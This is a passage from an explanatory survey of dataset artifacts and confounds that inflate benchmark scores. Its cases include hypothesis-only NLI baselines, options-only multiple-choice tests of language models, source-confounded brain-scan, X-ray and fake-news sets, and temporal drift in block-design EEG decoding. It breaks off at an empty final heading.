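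SNLI still contains the old clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper on training models to rely less on these clues, again found "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the main signs of contradiction.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, is an example of how benchmark makers now report the hypothesis-only control. Two versions of the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 had F1 scores between 77% and 88% with both sentences and between 21% and 29% with the hypothesis alone. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The paper concludes that the benchmark is robust against simple artifacts because the hypothesis-only scores are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

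The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. If the F1 score is an average over three equally common classes, a model that always answers "neutral" scores only 16.7%. A model that mostly answers "neutral" when it has no premise would fall below 33.3% even if the hypotheses contain clues. A classifier trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses would be a stricter test, because it could learn patterns specific to that benchmark.

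### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers increasingly have language models write benchmark items, which is faster and cheaper than paying workers. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's workers and the same captions, then trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. A BERT-based classifier scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the hypotheses written by people.

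The models repeated themselves much more than the workers did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears over 10,000 times in the training set that GPT-4 wrote. The word "swimming" appears 16,281 times, so if the three labels are equally common, roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain it. Some of the words that gave away the label came straight from the prompt. A longer version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, reports that a simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses, while a ten-word classifier on SNLI barely beat the majority baseline.

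GPT-4's writing patterns also resembled those of the workers. A BERT classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. They tested unfiltered output from models released in 2023, so their results don't show how much a newer model or careful filtering would help.

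### Story endings without the story

The Story Cloze Test presents the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, one right and one wrong. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the test, said that any model that did well would show "some level of deeper story understanding". People score 100%, and always giving the more common answer scores 51.3%, according to *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017).

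The benchmark's makers had the same worker write both endings to a story, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising the better writer. They also tried nine baselines, and all scored close to chance. But Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, suspected that people write differently when asked for a wrong ending. Wrong endings were slightly shorter on average (8.47 words against 8.75) and had fewer pronouns and exclamation marks and more negative words such as "hates".

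A logistic regression trained on the length, word sequences and four-character sequences of the endings, without the stories, classified single endings correctly 64.5% of the time. In the actual test, which requires choosing between two endings, it scored 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best published result. Adding a language model that used the stories raised the score to 75.2%, the best at the time. The nine earlier baselines had missed these clues because none used the right features.

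A revised version of the story-ending test reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a BERT model given only the endings scored 80.6% on the original test and 69.1% on the revised one. Given the stories as well, it scored 90.1% and 82.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model achieved 76% of its improvement over guessing from the endings alone on the original test, and 60% on the revised one.

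### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, retrained existing models with either the question or the passage removed. They removed the question by assigning each passage a random one, and the passage by replacing it with a random passage or with gibberish that contained the candidate answers.

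| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the first four rows, the "question" is a sentence with a word or name missing. In SQuAD, the model has to mark the answer in the passage, and F1 measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

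Kaushik and Lipton considered SQuAD and CNN better constructed than the other benchmarks. CNN's makers had replaced all names with anonymous codes, so a model couldn't learn facts about particular people. But guessing is also much harder in CNN, because its passages contain 26 candidate names on average and a random guess is right only about 4% of the time. A model given only the passage scores 38.3%, so its lead over guessing is still nearly half that of the full-input model. SQuAD's very low question-only score is partly due to its format, because a model without the passage has no real text in which to mark an answer.

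A model can also score well on partial input for reasons other than how someone wrote the text. When the missing word in the Children's Book Test was a verb or a preposition, one model did slightly better from the sentence alone (55.7% and 56.9%) than with the 20 preceding sentences (52.5% and 55.2%). Anyone who knows English can often fill in a missing preposition without the rest of the story, so the score is poor evidence of reading comprehension even without an annotation artifact. In bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks built from templates, a model given only the question scored 91% on one task, compared with 93% for the full-input model.

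### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar test, in which a model sees the options but not the question. Current language models can attempt this without any training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models 5 to 25 worked examples and tested them on three benchmarks with four options per question. The models beat the majority baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text. People wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

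Balepur and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the models' success. If these models had memorised the test, they should have been able to name the correct letter when the options were blank or identical, but they didn't do much better than the majority baseline. Judging each option by itself didn't explain all of their success either, which suggests that the models were comparing the options. They could also sometimes work out the missing question. In 43 cases, Llama 2 invented a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one.

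Training raises the scores further. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone:

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
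| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU consists largely of questions from human exams. MMLU-Pro is a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, increasing the number from four to ten. Although the extra options make a random guess less likely to be right, the model trained on the options alone scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro. It closed 19% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common.

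The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted without training. A prompted baseline can therefore miss much of what a trained one detects. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Prompted models that don't see the question do worse on it than on the original, but the trained model did better.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the prompted test with 12 newer models, including GPT-5, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

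The models' written reasoning offers some evidence of how they answered without seeing the question, though it may not be what produced their answers. Some of the reasoning was shallow. One model chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item not found in a kitchen, and it no longer found the answer when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and guessed the question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly.

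*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer from those options doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The classification is imperfect, since the model that compared the questions agreed with a human annotator on 82% of items.

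A model that infers a science question from its answer options and then answers it has used some knowledge of science, so the item may be acceptable in a benchmark of science knowledge. But the item is faulty if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model understands the question it is given, because the model can answer without seeing the question.

The effect on comparisons between models is less clear. When Balepur and colleagues removed the items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks, the ranking of ten models stayed the same. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed places when they had to write answers without seeing any options. But writing an answer is a different skill from recognising one, so that change can't be put down to shortcuts alone.

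## Classes collected from different sources: medical images and news articles

Annotators leave clues in a text because they know which label they are writing for, but scans and articles that nobody made for a benchmark can also carry clues to their labels. This can happen through source-label confounding, in which the benchmark's makers collect the classes from different sources and an item's source then helps predict its label. Makers often have to combine sources because one source rarely supplies every class. A collection of rare tumours may contain no healthy brains, and a news agency doesn't set out to publish fake articles.

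Merging creates the problem. Within one collection the source is the same for every item, so it predicts nothing. After a merger of two sources, A and B, ranking every item from A above every item from B gives

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of positives that come from A − share of negatives that come from A)

For the two hospitals in the earlier example, this gives ½ + ½ × (400/450 − 100/550) = 0.854, as before. The AUROC is 0.5 if A supplies the same share of both classes, however different the two sources' images look, and 1 if A supplies every positive and B every negative. In the second case, a model that recognises the source perfectly gives the same answer for every item as a model that recognises the disease perfectly, so the two score the same on any metric the benchmark uses.

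### Brain scans merged from three collections

Vangala and colleagues audited three public sets of brain scans used in much of the research on automatic tumour classification. The most widely used, the Nickparvar set, has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images in four classes: three types of tumour and "no tumour". Its creator assembled it from three earlier collections. According to the audit, the no-tumour scans came from one of them and the tumour scans from the other two. Vangala and colleagues searched one of the tumour collections for the test images and found 201 of the 1,200 tumour images and none of the 400 no-tumour images.

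Their metadata-only baseline used the file features listed earlier, such as dimensions, file size and JPEG compression tables, which often differ between files processed with different software. The table compares the baseline's balanced accuracy with that of four image networks.

| Model | Tumour or no tumour | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.967 | 0.874 |
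| ResNet-18 | 0.965 | 0.862 |
| File headers only | 0.959 | 0.652 |
| Small hand-designed network | 0.830 | 0.589 |

On the two-way task, a classifier using only the file headers scores 0.008 below ResNet-50, a standard network in this research. Misclassifying about six more of the 400 no-tumour images would produce the same gap. On the four-way task, a classifier that recognised every no-tumour scan and guessed among the tumour types would score 0.5. The header classifier scores higher, so the headers also contain some information about tumour type. But their chance-corrected share is lower on this task, which makes them a weaker alternative explanation for the best network's score.

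The networks receive only the pixels, not the headers. But the processing that produced the headers also affected the pixels, through resizing patterns, brightness and framing. A network could identify the source from these traces and predict the label about as well as the baseline does from the header. A network that recognises tumours could also score 0.967. Vangala and colleagues therefore claim only that the headers and the networks have similar information about the label, not that they use the same cue.

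Differences in processing are enough to mislead a network. Jabbour and colleagues smoothed chest X-rays using two pairs of filters, applying one filter from a pair to each image. A network could tell the more distinct pair apart with an AUROC of 0.98. They then trained a network to detect heart failure on images in which the filter matched the diagnosis. On test images without that link, it did significantly worse than a network trained without it.

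In the brain-scan audit, Vangala and colleagues also tested the networks on SARTAJ, one of the collections that went into the Nickparvar set, after removing every image the two had in common. Balanced accuracy on the four classes fell by only 0.030 on average, and the best network lost more on the tumour types than on the no-tumour class. If the networks had learned only that scans resembling SARTAJ's show tumours, they should have failed on SARTAJ's own no-tumour scans. These results suggest that they learned something more, although only 559 images remained for the test and some of SARTAJ's labels are known to be wrong.

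### Why removing duplicates didn't help

The Nickparvar set's training and test images also overlap. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) have a near-duplicate in the training set. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 192 come from a patient who also appears in the training set.

The usual fix is to delete the duplicates and score the models again. When Vangala and colleagues did this, balanced accuracy on the four classes rose by 0.009 on average. The best network stayed at 0.950, and the weakest improved from 0.589 to 0.622. Accuracy may not have fallen because the duplicated images were harder than the rest, because the networks had not trained long enough to memorise individual scans, or because the other clues make the task so easy that memorising scans does not improve accuracy.

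Deleting duplicates doesn't change the sources, so the scans with and without tumours still come from different collections. Steady scores after the deletion therefore don't show that the benchmark is sound. Published accuracies on these sets often exceed 98%, which had made the problem look nearly solved. Vangala and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show whether the published classifiers recognise tumours.

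### A shortcut that stops at the test set

The audit included a set of children's chest X-rays as a control because none of its 624 test images duplicates any of its 5,216 training images. A common method of finding duplicates, which compares short fingerprints of the images, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images as copies, apparently because X-rays of the same body part in the same pose look so alike. Vangala and colleagues instead measured the correlation between shrunken versions of the images, and this flagged none.

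In this set, by contrast, the file headers predicted the label almost perfectly within the training images (0.992) but no better than chance on the official test images (0.496). A high score on the official test must therefore come from something other than the headers, though that could still be another shortcut, such as one in the pixels that the headers don't reflect.

The choice of split therefore determines what a score on these X-rays can show. If a researcher ignored the official test set and divided the training images at random, the link between header and label would be the same in both parts. For the brain scans, the official split also has the same link in its training and test sets.

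### Genuine news from a single agency

The ISOT corpus, which is widely used to train fake-news detectors, has the same fault in a more extreme form. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published accuracies on it often exceed 98%.

Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for genuine articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news", for fake ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* trained a classifier on this field alone, and it scored an F1 of 1.000 on held-out articles.

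The audit also removed two leaks from the text. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, usually in the opening line. In a simple random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a logistic regression from 0.9935 to 0.9814, or 1.21 points. This drop reflects only those two leaks, because the model that scored 0.9935 already used only titles and articles, although the audit describes it as the effect of removing all three leaks, including the subject field.

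The remaining signal is spread throughout the articles' writing style. Deleting the 1,000 single words with the most weight in the model still left an F1 of 0.926, and training on just 543 articles gave 0.933. The strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and weekday names, which are typical of agency reports. Those of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which are typical of web pages. These terms have little to do with whether an article is true.

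To test how far this style carries over, the audit trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. The genuine articles were about politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake articles were also split by subject. The best simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Most of that drop occurred because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When fakes are rarer, the same false alarm rate produces more false alarms for each fake caught. With the original proportions restored, F1 was 0.943.

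DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifier on the ordinary split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but much worse on the new subjects, with 0.259. By the published figures, it labelled about 77% of the genuine world-news articles as fake. Validation did not reveal the problem, because the validation articles came from the training subjects, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on them. A more capable model can fit a shortcut more closely and so score higher on the ordinary benchmark.

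Reuters was still the only source of genuine articles in these tests. The audit therefore trained three models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models' AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be correct 56.35% of the time.

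A difference in text length weakens this evidence. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average about 415. The models may have failed because the texts were short, because the sources were new, or both. The audit acknowledges this and proposes a test on full articles from other publishers.

The case against ISOT doesn't depend on LIAR, because all of the corpus's genuine articles come from Reuters and none of its fake ones do. A model that recognises Reuters would therefore get the same score as one that recognises the truth. After the audit removed the duplicates and the agency's name, its best simple classifier was still 99.1% accurate. That figure is a sound measure of how well the classifier separates Reuters articles from those of a particular group of other outlets. Earlier studies' scores may be just as reproducible, but they don't show that a model can judge whether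 a story is true.

### Pneumonia ranked by hospital

Medical researchers had found the same problem years earlier. Zech and colleagues added their hospital-only ranking (AUROC 0.861) to their chest X-ray study after external review. The hospital helped predict pneumonia labels because they were far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH Clinical Center.

Part of this difference was probably real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But part of it came from the labelling software, which counted a Mount Sinai case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The other hospitals used a stricter rule. An image's source can therefore help predict its label even if the patients are alike, because different people or programs assigned the labels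 at each source.

Pooling data from Mount Sinai and NIH did not make the network better at finding pneumonia among patients of the same hospital. Networks trained and tested at a single hospital had an AUROC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, and the pooled network scored 0.805 and 0.733 at the same hospitals. Pooling appeared to help a great deal only when the single-hospital scores were compared with the pooled network's AUROC of 0.931 on patients from both hospitals combined.

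Source can matter even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the light and dark areas reversed. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). But about 93% of these scans came from the wards, so by the formula above, ranking patients by department would give an AUROC of only about 0.51, barely better than chance.

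### COVID-19 without the lungs

In early 2020 many researchers built COVID-19 detectors using the same small public collection of X-rays from infected patients. It had few images of anyone else, so they took healthy images from older collections. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays and reported 98% accuracy.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a classifier needed to see the lungs to get such a score. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square, up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which of four collections each image came from. With the largest square, its AUROC for telling any two collections apart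 was between 0.928 and 0.999. It was 0.993 for the COVID-19 collection against the children's X-rays, the pair used for the 98% result.

This is a partial-input baseline, because the network still receives the edges of the image, which might contain some medical information, such as signs of a patient's age. But if every COVID-19 image comes from one collection, a network that recognises the collection will appear to detect the disease.

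In another experiment, Maguolo and Nanni kept the lungs covered but tested on healthy or otherwise uninfected patients from a collection absent from the training data. If the images contained no useful information without the lungs, the AUROC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.68 with one unseen collection, 0.62 with another, and between 0.36 and 0.42 with the children's X-rays. The network had probably learned what the uninfected collections in its training data looked like and classified anything unfamiliar as COVID-19, so scores below chance are also a sign that it was using the source.

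Maguolo and Nanni concluded that early reports of networks diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays with over 90% accuracy could be very misleading. They argued that every result using the COVID-19 collection should appear beside a baseline that detects the source. They also cited a team that gathered its own images of infected and healthy patients and reported an AUROC of 0.80, well below most other published results.

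### Skin cancer without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered up the evidence in stages. They used two standard sets of close-up skin images, the Atlas of Dermoscopy and the ISIC Archive, on which researchers train networks to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They trained and tested a new network at each stage:

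- They blacked out the inside of the lesion (the mole or growth), which left its outline and the surrounding skin.
- They covered the whole lesion with a black rectangle, which hid its outline but not its approximate size.
- They enlarged small rectangles to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which hid about 70% of the image and most of the information about size.

The scores fell at each stage but stayed well above chance. Even at the last stage, the AUROC was above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists in an earlier study. With completely black images, the AUROC was 0.5, which is chance, so the experimental set-up alone did not produce the higher scores.

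The comparison with dermatologists is only a rough one, because they judged a different sample of 100 images and had not trained on these data sets. The last stage also left a little medical information in the images. Lesions that needed a rectangle larger than 250 pixels kept the larger rectangle, so the network could still recognise the largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be large. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to the use of rectangles because a lesion's shape matters for diagnosis. But when they used masks that preserved the shape, their model did no better than models given no medically meaningful information.

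Bissoto and colleagues suspected that the pattern came from traces of how clinics took the pictures, such as rulers, ink marks, gel bubbles and dark corners, but they didn't identify the cause. Their evidence for a source effect is therefore less direct than the evidence from chest X-rays. The pattern persisted when they trained on one data set and tested on the other. An external test normally helps to expose a shortcut, but it can't expose one that both data sets contain.

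Their study undermined the assumption that a network with a good score on these images assesses lesions as a dermatologist would. They also gave a network maps of the features dermatologists look for, and it did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. Adding the maps to the full image did not improve performance either.

### Real photographs and generated images

Benchmarks for detecting AI-generated images combine sources by design, since the real images come from cameras and the others from image generators. The files usually differ in other ways too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that photographs are typically JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while people often save generated images as PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly.

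Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied GenImage, a large benchmark with this fault. Its real images are JPEGs of many sizes, and its generated ones are PNGs in four fixed square sizes. When they compressed the generated test images, a detector trained on part of GenImage classified many of them as real photographs. This alone didn't prove that the detector was relying on compression, because compressing an image could also erase the traces left by a generator.

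They therefore ran the same detector on real photographs of faces in PNG format, which have no such traces to erase. It recognised 80.45% of them as real. After light JPEG compression (quality 95) it recognised 94.84%, and after heavy compression (quality 60) it recognised all of them. Only the compression had changed, so the detector must have been using it as a sign of a real photograph.

Image size was another clue. The detectors resize every image to the same dimensions, which changes a large photograph more than a small one and leaves traces. Even without the difference in compression, detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data.

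When Grommelt and colleagues removed both differences from the training data, the accuracy of two types of detector rose by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not been trained on. Part of the poor performance on new generators had therefore come from the benchmark, although researchers had taken it as evidence of how much generators differ from one another.

Giving both classes the same file format and image size does not always remove metadata shortcuts. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEGs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996, but the two classes had different compression settings, and the file header alone was enough to separate them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every result they report on those faces. On 80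 screenshots, they could not distinguish any of their models' performance from chance.

A difference in file format can also distort conclusions about what affects a detector. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression seemed to improve one detector, raising its AUROC by 0.022. But the real images were already JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs, so compression degraded the real ones less. After the researchers saved every image with the same JPEG settings, the improvement halved to 0.011, and almost all of the rest came from a single generator.

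However, a strong link between format and label doesn't always explain a detector's score. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) examined CASIA v2.0, a benchmark of authentic photographs and photographs edited to deceive. About 60% of the edited images are TIFF files, and none of the authentic ones are. Classifying images only by whether they are TIFFs gives an AUROC of 0.798, as the formula above predicts, and using all the file metadata gives 0.924.

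The study's detector, which analyses how an image responds to repeated compression, scored 0.971 on the full benchmark. On the JPEG files alone, where the format can't help, it scored 0.990. It therefore didn't need the difference in format to score well, even though the metadata-only baseline was high. But its score fell to 0.835 when the researchers converted every image to JPEG at quality 85. That conversion may have erased evidence of the editing or other traces of how each file had been saved, and the scores alone don't show which.

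Some newer benchmarks remove these differences from the start. *AIGI-26* (2026) gives its real and generated images the same range of sizes, strips their metadata and saves them all with the same JPEG settings. But this doesn't correct detectors already trained on older data. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that the scores of two existing detectors, AIDE and SPAI, fall as JPEG compression increases, which makes them more likely to label a compressed image as real whether or not it is.

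## Classes recorded at different times: EEG decoding and membership inference

When researchers collect one class before another, the time of recording can predict an item's label, as the hospital or news agency did in the previous section. This problem, called temporal confounding, can occur even when every item comes from the same laboratory and machine. It has affected studies that decode brain activity and tests of whether a text was in a language model's training data.

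### EEG, drift and block designs

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages hundreds or thousands of times a second. In each trial of the decoding experiments discussed here, a person views one picture, and a classifier has to predict from the EEG what kind of object the picture shows.

The voltages also drift over seconds and minutes for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in the electrical potential of the skin. Trials close together in time therefore tend to look alike, whatever the person was seeing.

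The order of the pictures determines whether the time of a trial reveals its class. In a rapid-event design, pictures of different classes appear in random order, so the time of a trial is almost useless for predicting its class. In a block design, all the pictures of one class appear together, so if each class has only one block, the time of a trial is enough to identify its class. Block designs also have advantages. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, argue that people respond more consistently when similar pictures follow one another, which makes the brain's response easier to separate from noise.

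### The 82.9% result

Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, showed seven people pictures from 40 object classes in a block design. Each person saw 50 pictures of one class for half a second each, then a black screen for 10 seconds, then 50 pictures of the next class. The experiment took 1,400 seconds, divided into four sessions. Using recordings from 32 electrodes, a neural network identified the class about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29% with 12 classes. In 2017 the same group reported 82.9% with 128 electrodes and six people. Many other studies then used the data.

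The researchers assigned 80% of the pictures to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, and kept everyone's recordings of a given picture in the same part. A classifier therefore can't succeed just because it was trained on recordings of the test pictures. But the split doesn't separate the blocks, so every test trial came from the same 25 seconds as many training trials of the same class. A metadata-only baseline that used the person and the time of each trial, without the EEG, could score about 100%. At 100%, its chance-corrected share would be (100 − 2.5) / (82.9 − 2.5), or 121%.

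### The critique

Li, Johansen and colleagues at Purdue University challenged the result in *Training on the test set?* (2018). They reanalysed the published data and made new recordings of one volunteer. The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reported recordings of six people.

They first reduced each trial to a single reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so this should have removed most of the useful information. On the full trials, the original network scored 93.7% using the group's released code, higher than the published 82.9%. On the single readings it still scored 92.9%, so whatever it was using barely changed during a trial.

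Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same pictures, order and timing, and again with the pictures in random order. For their first volunteer, a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not treat time specially, scored 100% on the block-design recording, but none of the five classifiers scored above 2.7% on the random-order recording. With short films of 12 kinds of activity, the support vector machine scored 99.0% when the films were shown in blocks and 7.3% when they were shown in random order, where guessing would give 8.3%.

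This comparison is inconclusive, because a random order might also weaken the brain's response to each picture. A further test, similar to those of the Same Analysis Approach, avoids that problem. In the random-order recording, the pictures still came in 40 groups of 50, with a pause after each group. Li and colleagues gave each group its own arbitrary label and trained classifiers to predict it. Each group contained a random mixture of objects, so a classifier that used only the object would score about 2.5%. But accuracy on the unfiltered recordings was nearly perfect.

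Filtering out slow changes in voltage reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The 2017 paper described a filter that kept only frequencies between 14 and 71 cycles per second (Hz), but the researchers later told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. When Li and colleagues removed everything below 14 Hz from the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. On their own recordings, with the full filter, a convolutional network averaged 53.4% over the six people when predicting the true classes in the block design and 53.3% when predicting the arbitrary labels in the random-order design. The network therefore did as well when the labels followed only recording time as when they followed both recording time and the pictures.

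### Two sessions in different orders

If a classifier recognises brain activity caused by pandas, it should work whenever the person sees pandas. Li and colleagues checked this by training on one block-design run and testing on another from the same person. One volunteer completed three such runs, two with the classes in the same order and one with them in a different order.

Accuracy on unfiltered data fell sharply but stayed above chance between the two runs with the same order, and fell to chance between runs with different orders. The person, the pictures and the electrodes were the same, so the above-chance accuracy with the same order probably came from drift that followed a similar course in both runs. With the filter on, accuracy was at chance even between the two runs with the same order. This evidence comes from one person.

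Li and colleagues also trained on five of the original six people and tested on the sixth, holding out each in turn. Accuracy on full-length trials fell to between 2.7% and 3.4%, depending on the classifier. This drop is weaker evidence of temporal confounding, because EEG varies so much from person to person that a classifier could fail on a new person even if it had learned something real about objects.

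From these tests they concluded that a block-design result is unreliable if test trials come from the same block as training trials of the same class, or were recorded close to them in time. It is also unreliable if the training and test recordings present the classes in the same order. Recording a second session is therefore not enough by itself, and at least one later study did so without changing the order.

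### 40,000 presentations in random order

A random-order experiment with only 50 pictures per class might fail simply because it has too few trials, so the Purdue group ran a much larger one. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues showed one man 1,000 pictures from each of 40 classes, 20 times as many per class as in the original experiment. He viewed them in 100 runs, split across ten sessions of roughly six hours each over about half a year. Each run contained ten pictures from every class in random order. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a blank second.

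Eight classifiers attempted the task, with these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy (chance 2.5%) |
|---|---|
| EEGNet | 7.0% |
| Convolutional network from the earlier critique | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine | 5.0% |
| Simple two-layer network | 2.5% |
| SyncNet | 2.5% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | 2.5% |
| Network from the 2017 study | 2.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.1% |

Only the first three were significantly above chance. More data would probably not have helped these classifiers much. EEGNet scored 3.8% with a tenth of the data, 7.4% with half and 7.0% with all of it. Discarding the trials with the largest muscle and movement artifacts raised its score only to 7.3%.

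Ahmed and colleagues sum up the fault in the earlier work as "the EEG signal encodes a clock". They also conclude that identifying objects from single trials is infeasible with current standard methods. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that EEG contains some information about objects even when classifiers can't use recording time as a cue, but the eight classifiers tested extracted only a little of it from one person. The experiment doesn't rule out better results with other people or methods.

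### The original group's reply

Palazzo and colleagues, who include most of the original researchers, concede that drift inflated the 2017 score because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. They maintain that the data still contain a strong response to the objects. When they kept only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and their newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, 48.8%. They argue that such fast activity can't carry a correlation that lasts for minutes.

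They support this with two tests. The first used the 10-second blank screens between blocks. If a classifier trained on EEG from the picture blocks had learned when the EEG was recorded, it should assign the EEG from a blank screen to the class shown just before or just after it. Either answer counted as correct, so guessing would score 5%. Four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, which Palazzo and colleagues take as evidence that drift contributed very little.

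In the second test, they repeated the random-order experiment with six new recordings, 25 pictures per class and a single session of about 11.5 minutes. Chance level was 2.5%. Accuracy was 2.1% to 3.0% with the true classes and 5.1% to 11.4% with labels that followed the order of the blocks. They contrast this gain of at most 9 points over chance with the roughly 50 points that Li and colleagues had found.

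Palazzo and colleagues blame the difference on how the Purdue group ran its experiments. In the original study, sessions lasted about four minutes and people rested between them. The Purdue recordings lasted over 23 minutes, with no reported breaks and no eye-tracking to check that people were looking. Palazzo and colleagues argue that inattentive people respond little to the pictures, which leaves mostly drift in the recordings. They add that showing pictures for half a second each in random order makes the response to one picture run into the next.

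Palazzo and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person in their new recordings, while the original study pooled everyone's data. They expect pooling to force a classifier to rely on what people have in common, because drift differs from person to person.

### What still separates the two sides

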